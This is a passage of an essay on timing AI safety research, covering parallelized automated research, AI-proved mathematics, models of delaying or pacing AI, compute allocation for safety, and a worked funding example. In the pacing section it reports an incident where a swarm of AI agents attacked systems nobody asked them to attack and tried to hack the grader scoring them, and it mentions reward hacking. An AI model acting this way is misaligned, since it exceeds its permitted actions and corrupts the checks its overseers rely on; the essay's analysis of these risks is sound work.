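Since then, companies have made RLHF a standard part of training, and researchers can now study the problems Christiano wanted to get to, such as reward hacking, in real models. This supports his claim that the simple method had to come first. But the rest of the sequence is far from finished, and Christiano still doubts that any single current approach is enough to control superintelligence. He says his early schedule for the language-model version and the first prototype of its successor was too optimistic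 by a factor of about 2.5.

So RLHF probably passes the ratio test, and it also passes Soares's stricter test if it moved the later steps forward by more than a few months. Nobody knows whether it did, because that depends on when someone else would have built RLHF. If a company would have built it a year later for commercial reasons, both the benefit and the harm lasted about a year.

### The tools for dividing up research

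If AI systems take over research, there could soon be millions of researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, asks how many of them could work usefully at once. The usual growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already.

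Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times. With an accurate simulator, they could run many of the tests at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and assumes that the amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work. If today's tools can keep only a thousand AI agents usefully busy, another nine thousand add nothing until somebody improves the tools.

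What happens after AI automates AI research then depends on how fast those tools improve.

| How fast the tools improve | What happens to AI progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research input grows | It accelerates as the usual models predict |
| Faster than the technology being developed, but slower than the research input | It still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | It may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

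Two limits are especially important for AI research. First, some calculations in every training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment shorter. Second, agents have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

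AI agents can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-off jump in how many can work together. Agents might also get better at choosing experiments, which would shorten a chain of research steps by removing unproductive ones. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental judgement of AI models with that of human experts. It estimates that the value of this judgement, measured as the computing power it saves, doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. One set of assumptions in the AI Futures Project's model had put the figure at about eight points. Using 4.6 instead raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better judgement alone makes progress accelerate.

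Nobody has directly measured the limit on parallel work. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to see when extra agents stop helping. This would measure the limit for capability research, but safety planning also requires knowing the limit for safety research. If safety research reaches its limit first, more AI researchers would bring the anchor date closer without making the safety work ready any sooner.

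### Long-open problems solved in weeks

In the second half of 2026, AI finished several pieces of mathematics that people had expected to take years or decades. These results are the best evidence so far on whether AI can speed up theoretical work that requires many successive steps.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote a computer-checked version of a proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. People had expected this to take years, but the agents did it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. If "years" meant three, the agents worked about a hundred times faster than expected, and at that rate one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take three months.

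The first attempts failed in the way Trammell's argument would lead us to expect, with the agents losing track of the project and no longer cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the platform keeps all the statements in a single tree that records which depend on which. An agent can prove that step ten follows from step nine while another agent is still proving step nine. So people or agents don't have to build the argument in order, even though the finished version is a long chain.

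This works only if step nine is true, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Even the agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, records that one morning the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

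Wiles had already supplied the ideas for that proof, but the Navier–Stokes problem needed new ones. The problem asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents showed in 88 hours that the equations can break down, doing the equivalent of a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had been developing since about 2021. People had therefore already done several of the sequential steps, and the agents did the last one very quickly.

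The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence against the view that new concepts take a generation to develop. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought a proof would need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. He later speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI's help. Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it that November. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he found a promising combination of two ideas in a simpler setting, and Claude then went far beyond it. His timeline covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November.

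### Why alignment theory may not compress as well

These results make it hard to argue that conceptual work always takes decades. But mathematics has two advantages that alignment theory lacks. Mathematicians had already stated each problem exactly; Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. The agents could also test every step in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, so they could make a huge number of attempts and keep only those that worked.

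People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what they intended. This was easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement takes one line and was already in the main library of Lean mathematics. In alignment theory, finding the right statement is most of the work. Nobody can yet write "this AI will not deceive us" in a form that a computer could check, so ten thousand agents don't have the tree of statements that made the Fermat project possible and couldn't divide up the proof.

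Mathematicians can also accept a proof before they understand it. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of code, or about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Independent checks confirmed within a day that it was correct. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). An alignment theory of that length that no computer could check would be useless until people understood it, and reading it could take longer than AI took to write it.

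Williams thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, though nobody knows. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, capability research will speed up more than alignment theory, because researchers can test whether a model is more capable by scoring it. The anchor date would then come sooner, while the untestable part of the safety chain would take as long as before.

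A planner should now count the years of work that only people can judge. Suppose that a 25-year chunk of research consists of 20 years of work that a computer can test and five years that only people can judge. If AI did the testable part a hundred times as fast from the start, the chunk would take about 5.2 years. On the mixed timeline, its chance of being finished in time would rise from 14% to 54%. Adding more agents would hardly help, because five years of human judgement would remain even if the testable part took no time. The 54% is an overestimate if the same AI also brings the anchor date closer.

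## Slowing AI to give safety research more time

People can try to delay the anchor date as well as forecast it. On the even mixture of the 20% and 5% timelines, a five-year research thread has a 55% chance of finishing in time. If governments or companies delayed every possible arrival date by one year, the chance would rise to 61%, and with a two-year delay it would rise to 68%. A delay also helps with serial research, which extra researchers can't do much to speed up, but it has dangers of its own.

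### State risk and step risk

Bostrom introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence*. State risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. Each year that countries keep nuclear weapons, for example, adds some chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

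Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to reduce the step risk, but state risk builds up in the meantime. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived today, and each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Each year of waiting also adds a 1% risk of catastrophe from other dangers, which a safe superintelligence would end.

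| Delay | Step risk on arrival | Risk while waiting | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 years | 10.2% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 years | 6.6% | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 years | 4.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| 15 years | 0.7% | 14.0% | 14.6% |

The first year of research removes four percentage points of step risk, and the seventh removes about one. The eighth would remove only 0.8 points, which is less than the risk added by waiting another year, so the best delay is seven years. If the other dangers added only 0.1% a year, the best delay would be 17 years. If they added 5% a year, any delay would increase the total risk.

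In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to quantify this trade-off. He guessed that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add only about 0.0001 points of existential risk a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Human-made dangers are much larger, but even Nick Beckstead's figure of 0.16 points a year for all risks other than AI is well below the one point that McAleese guessed a year of research would remove.

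Yet Beckstead found the question too close to call, mainly because the risk from AI was only 5% in his survey, so research had less risk to remove. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have more to gain from delay, as long as they also think research can reduce the danger.

The people who decide when to launch AGI may not want the delay that is best for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. Such actors might launch sooner if safety techniques improve, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

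### When faster development lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want technology as a whole to develop faster. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is:

total risk = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

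chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

Suppose humanity has to pass through a period in which the yearly risk is 0.5% before reaching safer technology. If the period lasts 50 years, the yearly risks add up to 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78%. If technology develops twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance of survival is 88%. If technology stops developing during the period, the 0.5% risk continues every year until a catastrophe happens.

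This assumes that more advanced technology will eventually be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect so because richer people are willing to give up more for safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a curve economists use for pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer.

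The benefit of moving faster can be small. In a simulation with a present risk of 0.1% a year, humanity had about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raised that by 0.7 percentage points.

The result for step risk is less clear. Suppose that doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly step risk by 2^ζ. Development then takes half as long, so the total step risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total. Doubling the speed increases the total by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and reduces it by 29% if ζ is 0.5. For AI, ζ could well be above 1, because hurrying leaves developers less time to learn from one model before they build the next.

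In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate is positive whenever there is any state risk. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping technological growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is a much weaker argument against slowing AI for a few years, because it is about speeding up every technology equally. They give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up while protection improves at its own pace, and there acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Slowing AI while safety research continues does the opposite, and changes the order in which technologies arrive. They also assume that governments spend the right amount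 on safety, and say that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies.

### What people alive today would gain or lose

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people alive today count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Not building superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

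Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

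These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. If people can also wait for safety research, the best delay in most of Bostrom's cases is a few years at most. The best delay is longest when research progresses fairly slowly but is still worth waiting for, especially if the initial risk is high. It is shorter when progress is very fast, because nobody needs to wait long, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

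Bostrom's model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. If the yearly loss from waiting in the earlier example is 2.5% instead of 1%, the best delay falls from seven years to three. But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people are still far from old age. The world has 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of its population. With a yearly loss of 0.8%, the best delay in the example is eight years.

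Leaving out future generations makes an even bigger difference. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity's long-term future if they lowered existential risk. In a note accompanying the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover this perspective too, and that the paper alone can't settle which timeline would be best. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

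Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly but pausing before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to be very fast for some weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. Research would stay fairly fast for about a year, return to its pre-AGI pace for several years, and then become very slow. The best pause therefore often lasts between a few months and a few years. In one case where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

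A pause also gives people time to test a system and use the results to decide when to launch it. In Bostrom's model, the chance that a system fails a test equals its true chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance stayed the same, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. The tests can therefore expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

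### Paying for safety with computing power

A lab can also slow capability research by moving some of its computing power to safety. In November 2026, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled this choice during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. The model works as follows:

1. **Computing power.** The lab's total doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.
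2. **Capability.** The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for capability research, and stronger models also speed it up. Halving capability research's share delays the end by 4.1 months.
3. **Safety knowledge.** Half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as lessons from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
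4. **Risk.** At each moment, risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge). Both kinds of risk increase as AI becomes more capable, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.
5. **The limits.** A regulator looks for the safest plan that costs customers no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

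At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up enough computing power to raise safety research's share to a constant 14.8%, the chance falls to 58%. If they give up the same value of services but most of the extra safety research happens early, the chance falls to 51%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power going to safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability.

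Early safety spending reduces risk more because safety knowledge lasts. What researchers learn in the first month reduces risk for the whole takeoff, compared with only one more month for what they learn in the seventeenth. Early research also comes before most of the danger, since three-quarters of it arises in the second half of capability development. Customers lose less from early spending because the lab starts with an eighth of the computing power it will have after 18 months, and its models are weaker.

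Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and early safety spending reduced this to 14%. The two results are closer than they look because the total risk, which the model then converts into a probability, falls by almost half in each case.

### When capability research should pay

A lab slows AI down if it takes computing power from capability research, but not if it takes it from customers. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it prolongs the danger at each level and makes customers wait longer for better models. It also delays the end of the takeoff, when the lab no longer needs computing power for capability research and might be able to give it to customers.

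The better choice depends on the share of computing power customers would get at that point. If it would be above 63.5%, customers lose so much from delay that it is better to take the computing power from them during the takeoff. If it would be lower, capability research should give up some computing power as well. The table shows the chance of catastrophe with the best schedules Gan found.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers pay | Capability research may pay; customers later get 95% | Capability research may pay; customers later get 45% |
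|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

It hardly matters whether a small computing budget for safety research comes from customers or from capability research. As the budget grows large, customers have little computing power left, so taking more from them becomes very harmful and slowing capability research becomes the better choice.

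A lab should also take computing power for extra safety work from capability research if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the total, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests Anthropic should slow capability research to do more safety work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

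### What Gan assumes

The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% follow from assumptions that nobody has tested.

| Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe | A worked example by the AI Futures Project |
| A 12-month pause at the start would reduce 75% to 40% | Gan's reading of the project's estimate for a stricter safety regime |
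| The lab starts with a 50/5/45 split | Gan's assumption |
| Half the risk is state risk | Gan's assumption |
| Safety knowledge never goes out of date | Gan's assumption |
| The danger ends when the takeoff ends | Gan's simplification, matching how the project counts its 75% |

The last assumption is especially important. In one version where the danger continues after the takeoff, a constant safety share that meets the 11.5% limit leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The advice about who should pay barely changes, so it is more reliable than the probabilities.

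If safety research achieved less than about 16% of what Gan assumes, slowing capability research would in itself increase the risk, because the extra months of danger would add more risk than the research done in them removed. If safety research also advanced capability, a regulator who didn't know this in advance could choose a much worse plan than one who did.

### An extra year early or late

Many supporters of a slowdown think that a year gained just before AI becomes dangerous is worth more than a year gained earlier. Either way, safety researchers have one more year before that point, but the timing of the slowdown determines which AI systems they have during that year.

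Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this difference is enormous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people effectively or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but considers today's models an almost endless source of insight.

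An early pause may also delay AI by less than the length of the pause. In Gan's model, if capability research stopped for the first 12 months of the takeoff while the lab kept adding chips, the larger stock of chips would speed up the research once it resumed, and the takeoff would end only about five months late. A 12-month pause just before the end would delay it by the full 12 months.

But Gan's best schedules usually slow capability research most at the start of the takeoff. An early cut gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each later level of capability, and prolongs only the period when AI is least dangerous. This conflicts with Bostrom's and Amodei's view mainly because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff. In his model, shifting safety spending later, relative to what customers get, can be right only if safety research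 becomes more than about three times as productive by the end.

The disagreement is also narrower than it seems. Gan's takeoff begins when AI can already automate coding, so even its start would have counted as late in 2023. None of these arguments would have supported slowing language models before researchers could learn much from them, except to give more time to theoretical research that doesn't need such models.

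Waiting until the last moment to pause is also risky. Bostrom expects that AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by raising the stakes of competition between rival countries. People would also have to recognise the last safe moment, which is hard when they disagree about how capable the models are. If they miss it, the slowdown may achieve nothing, which is worse than wasting some time by starting somewhat too early.

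### How much time the proposals would gain

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

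He thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them for alignment. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He doesn't use "pacing" to mean that companies stop training models.

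In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds proposals for legislation. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this optimism about safety more than he argues for it.

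The AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but wants a much longer slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates of how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
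| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row is a generous case in which the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during these delays, which is probably why they gain so little time.

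So the waiting period alone would be much shorter than the one or two years Amodei hopes for. On the mixed timeline, a four-month delay would raise the chance that a five-year research thread finishes in time from 55% to about 57%.

Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough. His group thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, even if AI does much of the safety research. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China were determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

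### Rivals, and the costs of restraint

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much time alignment needs, which largely determines whether China has to take part in a slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a rival needs about a year to catch up, so the leading country could slow down for a year without losing its lead. It would need a treaty only if its safety programme took longer, such as two years or more. People who expect China to break a treaty, or who think it is already close behind, may therefore reject a long slowdown even if they agree it would help safety research.

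*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) argues that people should at least make it possible to slow AI down if evidence shows this is necessary. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the basic problem: if humanity could survive only by restraining AI, then refusing to restrain it would mean accepting extinction. Leaving alignment research to AI systems doesn't remove the problem, because they also need time to do it.

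He acknowledges that governments can monitor large collections of chips, which come from a very specific supply chain, much more easily than research on algorithms. If better algorithms made each chip twice as effective every year, a secret project with 5% of the permitted computing power could match today's permitted projects after a little over four years. A long slowdown therefore has to limit algorithmic progress as well, or become stricter over time.

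Carlsmith also points out that it is simpler to stop AI development than to decide when it may continue. An international body might have to inspect models and approve the next step, and countries may not want to share their algorithms with it. If a complete halt is short, countries will face this problem sooner than they would like.

A slowdown could do more harm than good. International control of AI could concentrate power in a few hands, and a badly designed agreement could help authoritarian governments catch up. A clumsy policy might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Capabilities could also build up while restrictions are in place and reach society all at once when they end. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would show a good deal of restraint as it approached transformative AI.

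Others oppose delay because people would die in the meantime whom AI could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths. For people who count only those now alive, that delay is justified if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI could prevent all the deaths, the threshold would be about 0.8 points.

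### Limits on capability instead of dates

A government could also set a limit based on what AI can do, keeping AI below a certain level of capability until safety research was ready for the next level. The research then couldn't be late as long as everyone respected the limit. But enforcing the limit requires measuring capability, and the leading companies disagree about how to do that.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest using perplexity, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word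 as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that companies can calculate in the same way on the same text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

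These objections are serious. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but one has had months of extra reinforcement learning that rewards finishing long tasks. That model might be able to do a week of AI research alone while the other can't, yet both would be under the same limit. A company could also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at research. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could also lead to more reward hacking.

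The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. This avoids measuring capability, but Carlsmith's point about algorithms also applies, because the same computing power will achieve more each year. Whatever measure governments choose, they will probably still have to make disputed judgements about particular models. Lifland sees no way to avoid such judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers having governments make them to trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

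Governments have not yet set a limit of either kind. Under the White House's September 2026 accord, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research. Safety teams should therefore still plan for AI to arrive without a slowdown.

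## Ordering several lines of research: a worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a funder must decide which of four research threads to start immediately and which to delay for two years. All four need to take effect before the same anchor date, the arrival of transformative AI. The chances in this table and the costs and lead times that follow are illustrative.

| Chance that the date has not arrived | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | After 12 years |
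|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main timeline | 80% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Earlier timeline | 45% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 3% |

The main timeline lies between Ord's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The earlier one is nearer to the AI Futures Project's.

The four threads are:

- **A test suite for AI models.** This is mostly software and takes two years. If the funder waits two years, better coding agents will cut the cost to a quarter.
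- **Physical defences against pandemics,** such as respirators and air filters. These take four years, and the cost stays the same.
- **A foundational theory** of what goals and rational agents are. This takes people ten years, or two if AI systems can take it over and finish it.
- **A question about the world after superintelligence,** such as how to divide up galaxies. This takes two years, but there is a 90% chance that AI will answer it anyway.

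Each thread costs one unit if it starts now. All threads are equally valuable if they finish in time and worthless if they don't. Starting later doesn't change how long a thread takes. A thread's score is its chance of finishing in time and being needed, divided by its cost. In the table, h is the chance that handing the theory over to AI works.

| Thread | Score if started now | Score if started in two years | Better choice |
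|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6 | Wait |
| Pandemic defences | 0.65 | 0.50 | Start now |
| Theory, people only | 0.30 | 0.25 | Start now |
| Theory, AI finishes it | 0.80 × h | 0.65 × h | Start now |
| Question about the world after superintelligence | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065 | Start now, if nothing better needs the money |

Waiting lowers the test suite's chance of being ready in time by less than a fifth but cuts its cost by three quarters. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the cost fell by only a fifth.

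The score is above 1 because one unit of money will pay for four test suites in two years' time, each with a 65% chance of being ready. It shouldn't be read as a probability. A funder who needs only one suite could wait and spend the saved 0.75 units on other work. Waiting lowers the suite's chance of being ready by 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if the other work scores at least 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Pandemic defences and the theory both do. The question about the world after superintelligence doesn't, so a team whose only other option is that question should build the suite now.

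For the theory, relying on AI to finish is better than relying on people alone if h, the chance that the handover works, is above 37.5% (0.30 / 0.80). We guessed earlier that there is a 40% chance somebody sets AI to work on it and a 50% chance people can check the result, so h is only 20% and the score is 0.16. But the first two years of work may be much the same either way, so theorists can start before they know whether AI will be able to take over.

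If the funder can start only one thread now and another in two years, it should start with the one whose score would fall more with the delay. Waiting lowers the defences' score by 0.15 and the theory's by 0.05, if people do all of the theory work. Starting with the defences gives a total of 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90, while starting with the theory gives 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. The theory takes the longest, but it loses less by waiting because a ten-year project will probably be late even if it starts today.

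### The same choices with an earlier date

| Thread | Score if started now | Score if started in two years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.0 | Wait |
| Pandemic defences | 0.25 | 0.15 | Start now |
| Theory, people only | 0.05 | 0.03 | Start now, if nothing better needs the money |
| Theory, AI finishes it | 0.45 × h | 0.25 × h | Start now |
| Question about the world after superintelligence | 0.045 | 0.025 | Start now, if nothing better needs the money |

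The scores still favour the same choice between starting now and waiting for each line of research, but the case for postponing the test suite is weaker. Waiting is worthwhile only if the suite's cost falls by at least 44%, compared with 19% on the main timeline. A funder who needs only one suite would also need a use for the savings that scores at least 0.27. Four-year pandemic defences score 0.25, so this funder would do slightly better to build the suite at once.

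The bigger change is in which thread should go first. If people have to do all of the theory, it now scores hardly more than the question about the world after superintelligence. But if the handover has an even chance of working, the theory loses 0.10 by waiting two years, exactly as much as the defences do, and with better odds it should go first. On the main timeline the defences always go first, because they lose 0.15 by waiting and the handed-over theory loses 0.15 × h, which is never more.

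### How long such work really takes

Four years is a reasonable estimate for pandemic defences. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, works out what it would take to protect the 16 million Americans whose work keeps essential services running, pricing one reusable respirator for each worker and 10 million portable air filters for workplaces.

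| Ready within | Respirators | Air filters | Total | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $800 million | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | None |
| 3–5 years | $400 million | $500 million | $900 million | Trials of the equipment and of whole workplaces |
| 5–10 years | $400 million | $500 million | $900 million | The same, with time to build spare manufacturing capacity |

So rushing doubles the cost, which isn't worth it on the main timeline. If the risk is the same in each of the first two years, there is an 89% chance that the date hasn't arrived after one year, so a one-year programme at double the cost scores 0.45, compared with 0.65 for the four-year one. On the earlier timeline, the rushed programme scores 0.34 and the four-year one 0.25. An earlier date therefore changes how fast to build the defences, but not whether to start on them. It also gives the funder a better use for money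 saved on the test suite, which makes waiting the right choice for the suite again.

These costs leave out storage and replacement. Respirator filters typically last two to five years and facepieces five to ten, so a stockpile that is ready in 2028 would need new filters by 2033. Some defences are much further off. Against a pathogen that persists in the environment, Patel and colleagues recommend only building and testing prototype shelters for now.

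*The Four Pillars*, a plan for biodefence from October 2025, is more optimistic. It suggests that a concerted effort could stockpile 30 million respirators for the United States by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. The whole plan, which also covers making buildings resistant to pathogens and detecting outbreaks, might cost less than $1 billion. This implies a lead time of little more than two years. The defences would then score 0.80 if work on them started now and 0.65 if it started later, so the funder should still start now.

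Training researchers takes longer. According to US government statistics in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, people who received doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years from starting their doctoral programmes and 7.0 years from starting graduate school. A student who begins a doctorate in autumn 2027 would therefore finish in about spring 2033. By then, the main timeline gives even odds that the date has arrived. Students do useful research before they graduate, but a plan that needs a new generation of researchers working independently has to allow about six years before that work begins.

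It can take more than a decade for a new field to change what most professionals do. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) looks most closely at bioethics, which foundations began to support in the late 1960s. They had spent perhaps $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. A field that starts now and takes twelve years to get that far has a 25% chance of being in time on the main timeline and a 3% chance on the earlier one.

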